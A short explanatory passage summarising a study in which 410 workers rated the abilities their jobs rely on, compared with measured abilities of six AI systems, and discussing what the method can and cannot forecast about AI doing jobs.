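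Prunty and colleagues suggest judging what a job requires separately from what AI can do. They ask workers only about the job because, they say, its demands change slowly, while experts' forecasts of AI's abilities go out of date quickly. In their study, 410 employees in six fields rated how much their work relies on abilities such as memory, planning and understanding other people. The researchers then compared the ratings with the measured abilities of six AI systems. The systems' results varied more between abilities than between model families, which suggests that an employer can't escape most weaknesses by switching suppliers.

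The ratings show which abilities matter most to a job, but not how good an AI has to be at each. Forecasters can therefore use the method to identify which weakness to watch in a particular job, but not to predict when AI will be good enough to do that job.
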